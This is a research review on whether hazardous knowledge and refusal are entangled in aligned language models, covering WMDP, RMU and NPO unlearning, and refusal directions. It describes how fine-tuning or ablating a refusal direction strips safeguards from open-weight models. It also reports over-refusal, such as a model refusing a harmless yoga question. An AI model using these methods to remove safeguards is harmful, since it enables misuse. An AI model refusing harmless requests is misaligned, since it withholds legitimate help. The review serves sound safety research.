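# Entanglement of Hazardous Knowledge and Refusal in Aligned Language Models

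## Refusal, hazardous knowledge and unlearning

Aligned language models are trained by their developers to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. This training comes after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and it leaves in place much of what the model learned there. An aligned model may therefore contain information about which changes make a certain virus more transmissible, but refuse to give it to a user. A developer may want to remove this information in case someone bypasses the refusal, and also keep the refusal because the model still contains other dangerous information. Both are possible only if removing the information leaves the refusal working. Researchers call two properties entangled when changing what carries one also changes the other, because the two overlap or because one depends on the other.

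Some models know hazardous facts but refuse to state them. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on questions from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge. They asked each question twice, once with four answers to choose from and once as an open question. The models refused some of the open questions. In the multiple-choice versions of those questions, they chose the right answer about as often as they did for questions they never refused.

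Hazardous knowledge here means facts and skills, in a field such as biosecurity or cybersecurity, that could help someone cause serious harm. Refusal means declining a request because it is harmful, which is different from saying "I don't know." The two also seem to differ inside models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and reports that those made on safety grounds resemble one another internally more than they resemble refusals for lack of ability. The distinction matters to a developer who has tried to remove a fact from a model, because a model that then gives no answer may have lost the fact or may be refusing to share it.

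### Where the knowledge and the refusal come from

A language model computes its output from its input using parameters, also called weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, and each adjustment makes it a little better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Nobody selects the facts it should learn, but it learns some virology because the text includes virology papers and predicting them well requires that knowledge.

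In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether hazardous knowledge comes from pretraining by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one model on the full data and others on data filtered to remove text on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. None of the models went through formal instruction training. The model trained on the full data still reached about 50% on the biology questions of WMDP, where blind guessing gives 25%. The filtered models scored low, with no observed loss of unrelated ability. The knowledge was therefore present before any alignment and came from a fairly small part of the data.

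Models learn to refuse mostly in post-training, when the developer trains the pretrained ("base") model further on examples of good answers and on comparisons between better and worse ones. In these examples and comparisons, the better answer to a harmful request is a refusal. Researchers have also found traces of refusal in base models.

### Why public weights make refusal a weak safeguard

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter inputs and outputs and withdraw a faulty version. It loses both options when it releases an open-weight model, which *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines as one whose weights anyone may freely download. Anyone who has the weights can change them, and refusal is comparatively easy to change. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), malicious users can undo safety training by fine-tuning, which means training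 the model a little further on new data. The 2025 report cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse techniques meant to make open-weight models resist misuse.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the accidental loss of safeguards as a separate risk, because fine-tuning a model on ordinary, benign datasets can erode them. If the original developer then releases a repaired version, it helps only the users who install it.

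A model that lacks a fact cannot state it, even if its refusals fail. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *The WMDP Benchmark* and proposed unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. They mainly had closed models in mind. When the weights are public, anyone can tamper with the removal, and O'Brien and colleagues note that existing techniques for tamper-resistant models have consistently failed within several hundred steps of further training, sometimes far fewer. Their own models, pretrained on filtered data, resisted tampering for up to 10,000 steps. This evidence suggests that keeping knowledge out from the start is more robust than removing it afterwards, but it requires a developer who can afford to pretrain again.

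Filtering does not make refusal redundant either. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Only another safeguard, such as refusal, can then stop the model from using it.

### Layers, activations and directions

The components that knowledge and refusal might share are a model's layers, parameters and activations. Language models of the size discussed here have a few dozen layers, which process the text in sequence. For every token, each layer passes on a long list of numbers called an activation. Activations change with every prompt, while the model's parameters are fixed after training.

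An activation with *d* numbers is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space along which some property of the input, or of the coming answer, varies. The usual way to find one is the difference in means. Take a set $R$ of prompts that the model refuses and a set $N$ that it does not refuse, record the activation $h^{(\ell)}(x)$ at layer $\ell$ for each prompt $x$, and subtract one average from the other:

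$$r^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} h^{(\ell)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h^{(\ell)}(x)$$

Epifantsev and colleagues took refused and non-refused prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and subtracted the mean activation of the non-refused prompts from that of the refused ones. For example, if activations had only two numbers, and the refused prompts averaged (3, 1) and the others (1, 1), the result would be (2, 0), which means the two classes differ on average along the first axis but not the second.

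The formula returns a vector for any two sets of prompts, so the vector's meaning depends on which sets are chosen. If all the refused prompts were about weapons and all the others were about cooking, the difference would mix refusal with subject matter. A vector that separates two classes may also play no part in producing the answer. To test whether it does, researchers add the direction to the activations or remove it, and check whether the refusal rate changes. If the rate changes, the direction is a refusal direction. Removing a component to see what the model can no longer do is called ablation, and it works on parameters or whole parts of a layer as well as on directions.

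Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used such tools to compare base models with their post-trained versions. To locate knowledge, they ran a model on a true statement, such as that Paris is in France, and on a false one, such as that Seattle is in France. They then repeated the false run with the activation at one layer and token position copied from the true run. If this moved the model's answer from "false" towards "true", that layer and position carried some of the relevant knowledge. The resulting maps for Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.98 or more on all seven sets of statements.

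Refusal behaved differently in that Du and colleagues got clearly different directions from the base and post-trained models when they took the difference in means between harmful and harmless instructions. The post-trained model's direction also worked in the base model, but the base model's direction had only limited effect in the post-trained model. These results fit the view that refusal is added later, on top of existing knowledge. They provide little evidence about hazardous knowledge, because the facts in the experiment were about cities, number comparisons and translations, which no model has reason to refuse. Refusal can also use what the model learned earlier, so the difference in timing does not rule out entanglement.

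### Two methods of unlearning

Unlearning uses two datasets. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains material on which its behavior should not change. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) write in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the model should ideally behave like one trained only on the retain set. Retraining from scratch would achieve this by definition but is usually too expensive, so practical methods fine-tune the existing model to approximate the result.

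Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, works on the activations. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, has two terms. The first applies to the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert^2\right]$$

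Here $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activation of the model under training at token $t$ in one chosen layer, $L_x$ is the number of tokens in the text, $\mathbf{u}$ is a random vector of length 1 that stays the same throughout, and $c$ sets how far out along $\mathbf{u}$ the target lies. The term is small when every token of hazardous text produces the same large, meaningless activation. Li and colleagues observed that later layers then have trouble processing what they receive. The second term applies to the retain set:

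$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

$M_{\text{frozen}}$ is an untouched copy of the original model, so this term penalises any change in activations on harmless text. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain term. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a later variant, AdapRMU, that sets $c$ according to the size of the activations on the forget set.

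For biology, Li and colleagues used research papers as the forget set and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. Neither set contains requests paired with refusals, so RMU's loss does not directly train the model to keep refusing or to stop, and any change in refusal is a side effect.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, works on the model's outputs. The older approach, gradient ascent, simply runs training backwards on the forget set and makes the unwanted answers less and less probable. It has no natural stopping point. Zhang and colleagues found that the model soon fell apart and produced gibberish, which they called catastrophic collapse. NPO borrows from preference training, where a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer, and keeps only the worse ones:

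$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The fraction compares the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ in the model under training with its probability in the original model. It begins at 1. As it falls towards 0, the loss approaches its lower bound of 0 and the updates weaken. With $\beta = 1$, once an answer has dropped to a tenth of its original probability, the weight on its gradient is about 18% of its starting value, whereas under gradient ascent the weight would stay constant. As $\beta$ approaches 0, NPO becomes gradient ascent. On TOFU, a benchmark built from biographies of 200 invented authors, Zhang and colleagues achieved reasonable unlearning of half the data, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth. They usually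 combined NPO with a separate loss term for the retain set.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes the two methods by where they act, NPO on output probabilities and RMU on internal representations. They carry different risks for the developer in the opening case. NPO makes a given answer unlikely without specifying a replacement, so the probability shifts to other outputs, which could be a wrong answer, an admission of ignorance or a refusal. RMU disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text, and if the model needs that processing to recognise a request as dangerous, RMU may impair that recognition too.

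Unlearning one field of knowledge does more collateral damage to another when the two share structure. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) showed this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, using small models trained to keep biology separate from everything else to varying degrees. Their experiment did not include refusal, which is a behaviour rather than a field of knowledge.

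### What WMDP measures

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Li and colleagues published it in 2024 after spending more than $200,000 to develop it. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The benchmark is called a proxy because it would be dangerous to publish a list of dangerous facts, so the questions cover knowledge that precedes, is closely related to or forms part of dangerous knowledge. The team also removed anything its experts flagged as sensitive. The biology topics include the history of bioweapons, the reconstruction of viruses from genetic material, and research on enhanced pathogens.

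Every question has four options, so a model that guesses blindly scores 25% on average, which is the target for unlearning. A score well below 25% would be suspicious, because a model must know something about the right answers to avoid them more often than chance. In experiments by Li and colleagues, RMU lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 63.7% to 31.2% and its cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. If we crudely assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses, Zephyr-7B knew about 52% of the biology answers before unlearning and about 8% after.

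That remaining 8% may not reflect knowledge, because models can sometimes pick the right option from the wording of the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues built a separate subset of the biology questions to limit such shortcuts. Li and colleagues report that RMU also sharply reduced scores on the related MMLU questions about virology and computer security, including introductory material they had wanted to keep. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

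A low score also does not prove that the knowledge has left the model. Li and colleagues tested for this by training simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the correct answers from the unlearned model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance, but Li and colleagues acknowledged that the method might obscure knowledge more than remove it, because it alters only three layers. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still tests a new unlearning method on the WMDP benchmark, with RMU as a point of comparison.

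Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high WMDP score may know the separate facts but lack the reasoning to combine them into a working plan. Their scoring also doesn't measure refusal, because it takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's answer, even if the model would have refused in a free response. A developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge but preserve refusal can use WMDP to check the removal, but needs another test, in which the model can decline to answer, to check refusal.

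## What it means for knowledge and refusal to be entangled

Researchers who call hazardous knowledge and refusal entangled may mean any of four things. The first is only that a model refuses more often on some topics than on others, which is a claim about behaviour. The second and third are forms of overlap, in which the topic of a request and the decision to refuse it share either directions in the model's activations or parameters. The fourth is that the model computes its refusal from its recognition of the topic, and this dependence can exist without any overlap. Each claim needs its own test, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

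### Refusal rates by topic

To find out whether refusal correlates with topic, researchers send a model requests on several topics and count the refusals. But such requests usually differ in more than topic. A question about a pathogen may also be longer than a question about a human protein, or ask for more practical help. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group set the same protein-design task for targets at three risk levels: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a pathogen that calls for high biosafety precautions, and a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen or toxin. Prompt lengths did not differ significantly between the risk levels.

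In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models, whose refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A model that refuses everything would have a rate of 100% without distinguishing risky prompts from harmless ones, so they also calculated Youden's J, which is 0 when a model refuses both kinds equally often and 1 when it separates them perfectly. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Counting refusals also misses partial answers. On the riskiest prompts, nine of 18 models hedged but still helped.

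Even a strong correlation may have a cause outside the model. Anthropic's models refused far more than most, and 99.8% of their refusals carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues attribute this to the service users access the models through rather than to the models' weights. If they are right, refusal could correlate closely with topic without any entanglement inside the model.

Refusal can also correlate with a question's topic without correlating with the model's knowledge. Epifantsev and colleagues found that, within the hazardous fields of WMDP, whether a model refused a question had little to do with whether it knew the answer.

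### Shared directions

The usual measure of whether two properties share directions is cosine similarity. For vectors $u$ and $v$ it is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular (orthogonal). In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are close to perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, about 95% of random pairs have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so a cosine of 0.25 looks like strong evidence of sharing.

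Overlap between two directions may not indicate a common mechanism, because it can result from how researchers compute them. Suppose they use the difference in means, subtracting the same average activation for harmless prompts from the averages for two other sets of prompts. If the three averages are equally far from one another, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions are two of its sides, with a cosine of 0.5 whatever the prompts were about. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports cosines of typically 0.4 to 0.6 between directions for different kinds of refusal, most of them computed against one pool of harmless prompts, so these cosines are poor evidence of a common mechanism. The paper's experiments are better evidence, because adding any of the directions to the activations raised refusal rates in nearly the same way.

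*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) checks for this artefact and finds that it doesn't explain the separation between two directions in Gemma-2-9B-IT, one for refusing harmful requests and the other for refusing requests that concern the model itself. The cosine between them is 0.252, an angle of about 75 degrees. Ablating each direction selectively reduced its own kind of refusal, a pattern researchers call a double dissociation.

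These measurements compare one kind of refusal with another. For hazardous knowledge, the relevant cosine is between a refusal direction and a direction for the topic, and a small calculation shows why its size matters. Let the activation for a request be

$$a = \alpha k + \beta r$$

where $k$ is a vector of length 1 for the topic, $r$ is a vector of length 1 for refusal, and $c$ is the cosine between them. The number $\alpha$ is the strength of the topic and $\beta$ the strength of the refusal signal. Suppose that later layers decide whether to refuse by reading how far the activation extends along $r$:

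$$a \cdot r = \alpha c + \beta$$

The topic contributes $\alpha c$ to this reading, even though it is not itself a reason to refuse. Now remove the topic by projecting out $k$, which means subtracting whatever part of the activation lies along it. That part is $(a \cdot k)k = (\alpha + \beta c)k$, so what remains is

$$a' = \beta(r - ck), \qquad a' \cdot r = \beta(1 - c^2)$$

The table gives the readings for a hazardous request ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$) and a harmless question on the same topic ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 0$).

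| Cosine $c$ | Hazardous request, before removal | Hazardous request, after removal | Harmless question, before removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.20 | 0.64 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

At a cosine of 0.6, removing the topic direction $k$ lowers the reading by 1.56, from 2.2 to 0.64. Of this drop, 1.2 came from the topic and 0.36 from the part of the refusal signal that lay along $k$. At a cosine of 0.1, removing $k$ lowers the reading much less.

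Suppose the model refuses whenever the reading is above 0.8. At a cosine of 0.6, it refuses both the hazardous request and the harmless question before the topic is removed. Refusing the harmless question is an example of over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request, often because it shares vocabulary with harmful ones. Removing the topic would stop the over-refusal, but the model would then answer the hazardous request too. At a cosine of 0.1, the model refuses only the hazardous request, both before and after the removal.

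Real activations combine many more than two features. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) treats an activation as a sum of many feature vectors and proves a bound on the error from changing one feature while trying to leave the others unchanged. As in the two-feature case, the error in its numerical example is smaller when the features are closer to perpendicular.

### Shared parameters

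Two properties can use perpendicular directions but the same weights, because a single weight matrix writes to many directions at once. Testing for this requires a list of the weights that matter to each property. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, made such lists for the safety and the general ability of Llama-2 chat models. One of their scores for a weight $W_{ij}$ is

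$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

where $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's loss on an example $x$ from the dataset $D$. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2, for instance, scores 0.1. Scoring the weights once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions, then keeping the highest scorers each time, gives two sets, $A$ and $B$. A common measure of their intersection is the Jaccard index:

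$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index, which is a different quantity from Youden's J, is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. The value expected by chance depends on how many weights each set contains. If both sets are random and each holds a fraction $q$ of all weights, the index is about $q/(2-q)$, which is 0.015 when each set holds 3% of the weights and 0.33 when each holds half. An index of 0.3 could therefore mean extensive sharing if the sets are small, or no sharing beyond chance if each holds about half the weights.

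Showing that two sets of weights overlap more than chance would predict is also not enough to establish entanglement, because some weights matter to nearly everything a model does. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) includes a comparison that accounts for this in emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples begins to misbehave broadly. In all three models tested, the weight sets for different misalignment datasets overlapped more with one another than with a set for trivia questions. A comparable test for entanglement would be whether the weights for hazardous biology overlap with those for refusal more than the weights for harmless biology do.

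To isolate weights that served safety alone, Wei and colleagues took the set of weights that ranked high for safety and removed any that also ranked high for general ability. This left about 3% of the model's weights, which by construction do not overlap with the general-ability set. The result shows that some weights serve mainly safety, but not how many of the other safety weights also serve general ability. General ability is also a much broader category than hazardous knowledge.

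### Dependence of refusal on recognition

Wei and colleagues also say that to refuse a request for help with fraud, a model must understand what the user is asking for, recognise that it is illegal and harmful, and then decline. On this account, refusal depends on that recognition, so removing the recognition would remove the refusal even if the two shared no directions or weights.

The same calculation can show this with one change. If topic and refusal are perpendicular ($c = 0$), but an early layer sets the refusal signal from the topic by the rule $\beta = \alpha/2$, then $\alpha = 2$ gives a refusal reading of 1. Projecting out $k$ at a late layer, after the model has computed $\beta$, leaves the reading at 1. Projecting it out earlier makes $\alpha$ 0 when the model applies the rule, so $\beta$ is also 0 and the refusal disappears. A researcher who measured only the cosine at the late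 layer would have concluded that removing the topic would not affect refusal.

Ablation can detect such a case if researchers repeat it at different layers. When two properties overlap, removing one also weakens the other at the layer where they are read. When one depends on the other through an earlier computation, the removal has an effect only if it comes before that computation. Researchers also need to ablate each property and measure the other, because dependence can run one way. In the example, deleting the refusal signal would leave the model's recognition of the topic intact.

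Perpendicular directions do affect each other in real models. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, took the ordinary difference-in-means direction for refusal and found a second refusal direction exactly perpendicular to it. They ablated one at a time and tracked the other through the layers of Gemma-2-2B on 128 harmful instructions. Ablating either direction changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ satisfy it if, at every layer $\ell$ under consideration,

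$$\cos\!\big(x^{(\ell)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\!\big(\tilde{x}^{(\ell)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\!\big(x^{(\ell)}, \mu\big) = \cos\!\big(\tilde{x}^{(\ell)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\big)$$

where $x^{(\ell)}$ is the normal activation and $\tilde{x}^{(\ell)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\mu)}$ is the activation after ablating $\mu$ there and in the layers before. In words, ablating either direction leaves the other as strongly present as it was. Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions that came close to meeting this condition, so the independence of two directions is something researchers can look for and sometimes find. They did not test a topic direction against a refusal direction.

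Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested dependence more directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They used it to separate features that respond to harmful content from features, mostly later in the model's processing, that cause the refusal. They then suppressed the harm features and measured the effect on the refusal features. Averaged over seven kinds of harmful request, the suppression rate in Gemma-2-2B was 0.48, compared with 0.05 when they suppressed random features. In Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 0.51 and 0.19. The random comparison matters because damage to almost any part of a model may disturb its refusals somewhat, and this background effect was considerable in Llama.

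These results suggest that refusal depends partly on harmfulness recognition, the model's internal classification of a request as harmful. But recognition may require much less than hazardous knowledge. A model could classify a question about a nerve agent as dangerous from the name alone, even if it has no knowledge that would help someone make the agent. Whether unlearning threatens refusal therefore depends on how much recognition relies on the removed knowledge.

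### The argument for concern

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that removing dual-use knowledge can leave blind spots in a model's safety mechanisms. Their example is a model that loses its detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities and can then no longer identify and avoid similar vulnerabilities in new settings. They conclude that good safeguards may require some of the knowledge that developers want to remove. They present this as a risk rather than as an experimental finding. Applied to refusal, the argument needs four premises:

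1. Hazardous knowledge and refusal are entangled in aligned models.
2. The methods that remove knowledge alter the parts of the model involved in the entanglement.
3. Altering those parts damages refusal.
4. Developers cannot cheaply repair the damage.

The argument requires all four to be true. If they are, a developer cannot remove the knowledge and keep the refusal without considerable drawbacks.

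A correlation between refusal and topic cannot support the premise that knowledge and refusal are entangled, because a filter outside the model could produce the same correlation. The premise requires either that the two overlap or that refusal depends on knowledge. If it rests on dependence, refusal must depend on the knowledge the developer removes, not just on the ability to recognize a request's topic.

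Whether removal alters the relevant parts depends on the method. Projecting out a topic direction leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. RMU overwrites the whole activation on hazardous text, including any refusal signal, regardless of that signal's cosine with the topic direction. This damage would mostly affect requests about the removed topic, where the model should have less left to reveal. Damage that reaches requests on other dangerous topics is more worrying, because the model still has that knowledge.

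Some evidence on repair comes from the reverse experiment, which removes refusals instead of knowledge. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) used unlearning to remove refusals on one topic and measured refusals on the others. When they removed Mistral-7B's refusals on general safety, its refusal score fell from 67% to 10% on cybersecurity and from 96.5% to 39.5% on prompts about bias. They then repeated the training with a retain set that included refusals from the affected topics. The cybersecurity score ended at 69.5%, close to its original level, but the bias score reached only 56.5%.

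The retain sets in this experiment were at most three times the size of the forget set, so the remedy needed little extra data where it worked. But Mushtaq and colleagues included the extra examples during unlearning, so the remedy prevents damage to refusals more than it repairs it. They also needed to know which topics to protect, and a developer who removes hazardous biology may not know in advance which refusals will weaken.

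### A controlled test of collateral damage

The premise that altering the entangled parts damages refusal is a special case of the claim that the more structure two things share in a model, the more removing one harms the other. Most earlier evidence for this general claim was indirect. For example, *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) relates the entanglement of the knowledge in a prompt to what a model still reveals after unlearning. A simple statistical model could predict the outcome before unlearning with an AUC of up to 0.834, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the direction of the relation depended on the unlearning algorithm. Studies of this kind vary the data or the algorithm, so something other than entanglement may cause the differences.

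Wybitul and colleagues kept the data and the algorithms the same and varied the model. They trained six models of 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up about 3.7% of the tokens. To control how separate biology was from other knowledge, they used selective gradient masking, which restricts what the model learns from biology articles to a small group of its parameters. They trained one model without masking and the other five with masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps.

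To check that this worked, they averaged each test article's final-layer activations into one vector and compared the vectors for biology with those for other subjects. By all three distance measures, the two groups moved apart as the treatment increased, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%. As a control, they compared two groups that the treatment was not meant to separate: subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, and everything else. These also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

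They then unlearned biology from every model with three methods: weighted gradient ascent, which raises the loss on biology text while lowering it on the retain set; weight divergence regularisation, which trains on the retain set while pushing the parameters away from their original values; and RMU. To make the comparison fair, they measured the retain cost, which is the rise in loss on retained text, at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. A rise of 0.4 cuts the probability the model gives to each correct biology token to about two-thirds of its former value, on a geometric average.

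In the most separated models, the retain cost was about 4 times lower than in the untreated model under both weighted gradient ascent and RMU. Under weight divergence regularisation it was only about 1.3 times lower, and the error ranges overlapped. The retain cost under RMU was very small in all the models, about a hundredth of that under weight divergence regularisation. The model with 20% treatment was an exception under RMU, because its retain cost was about as low as in the most separated models although its biology was not much more separated than in the untreated model.

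Wybitul and colleagues also measured damage to subjects close to biology, which none of the methods tried to protect. Under weighted gradient ascent, the untreated model again lost about 4 times as much as the separated ones. Under weight divergence regularisation, the order was the same but the differences were small. Under RMU, there was no clear order.

This is the best evidence so far that shared structure causes collateral damage, but Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. Their training method also gathers biology knowledge into a small part of the network, which may make that knowledge easier to remove regardless of how its activations relate to the rest. The models are also tiny by current standards.

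The experiment also compared one kind of knowledge with another, rather than knowledge with refusal. The retain cost is an average over ordinary text, so it rises or falls gradually. Refusal is closer to a yes-or-no decision, so a small change in the signal may reverse it or make no difference, as in the example with a threshold of 0.8. Wybitul and colleagues also measured separation in activations, and a refusal that depends on recognising the topic could fail even in a model where the activations for knowledge and refusal were perfectly separate.

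## Evidence from activations on recognising harm and refusing

If a model refuses a request because it recognises the request as harmful, its activations should contain separate signals for harm and refusal, and changing the harm signal should change the refusal. Early experiments could not test this. They compared harmful requests, which the models nearly always refused, with harmless requests, which the models nearly always answered, so harm and refusal appeared together.

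### One refusal direction, then several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction from the activations mostly stopped the models from refusing a test set of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, normally lists the health benefits of yoga, but with the direction added it refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

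Removing the direction had little effect on general knowledge. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU without the direction and 79.9% with it, and Qwen 72B scored 76.5% and 77.2%. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell more consistently, by 2.3 points for Llama-3 70B. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is because the test includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to subjects that models refuse. The results indicate that general knowledge does not depend on refusal, but they leave open whether refusal depends on knowledge, which matters more for anyone trying to remove that knowledge.

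Arditi and colleagues also acknowledged that they did not know what their direction represented. They called it a refusal direction because of its effect, but it could equally represent "harm" or "danger". Gemma's reply about yoga is consistent with either interpretation.

Later work found that one direction was too few. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions with gradient descent, adjusting a vector step by step until adding or removing it changed refusals as required. In every model they tested, they found whole cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions. A cone here is the set of all vectors

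$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where the $b_i$ are perpendicular and the $\lambda_i$ are not all zero. The effect on refusal became less reliable as they added dimensions, though larger models supported more of them. Ablating several independent directions together also affected refusal more than ablating one, which suggests that each contributes something of its own.

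Finding the refusal direction by gradient descent also reduced the side effects of ablating it. Ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered Gemma-2-2B's TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating the gradient-descent direction lowered it only to 51.4. Across the seven models tested, the drop in score was about 40% smaller on average. Some of the damage that might look like entanglement therefore came from using an imprecise direction.

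Refusals for different reasons also rely on partly different components. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. Some directions also affect the wording of a refusal. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Gemma-2-9B-IT still refused when the direction for harmful content was added as it responded to questions about itself, but its use of content-safety vocabulary rose from 2.55 to 10.37 words per 100 tokens.

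### Harm and refusal at two token positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harm from refusal by comparing activations at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt. These positions differ because a chat system wraps each request in a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the request to mark where the model's turn begins. Both activations can carry information about the entire request, because each token's activation draws on all the tokens before it.

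All three models in the study refused harmful requests less often when the closing tokens were missing. The refusal rate fell from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B, and by smaller amounts in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B. This suggested that much of the refusal signal forms at the closing tokens, after the model has processed the request.

To test the idea, they needed requests on which harm and refusal come apart. Models accept some harmful requests, and they refuse some harmless ones. Llama-3-8B, for instance, refused to explain how to "strangle options", a question about financial trading. Zhao and colleagues first computed two average activations from the well-behaved cases, $\mu_{\text{RH}}$ for harmful requests that the model refused and $\mu_{\text{AH}}$ for harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored the activation $h$ of each misclassified request by which average it resembled more:

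$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{RH}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{AH}})$$

A positive score means the request is closer to the refused harmful ones. For example, an activation with cosines of 0.7 and 0.5 scores 0.2. A harmful request that the model accepts should score above zero at a position that mainly carries information about harm, and below zero at one that mainly carries information about refusal.

| Misclassified request | Resembles, at the end of the request | Resembles, at the end of the prompt |
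|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The activations grouped by harmfulness at the end of the request and by refusal at the end of the prompt. The grouping by harmfulness held across nearly all layers in all three models. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama-2. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens and found that only the activations at the last token of the request grouped both types of misclassified request by harmfulness in every model.

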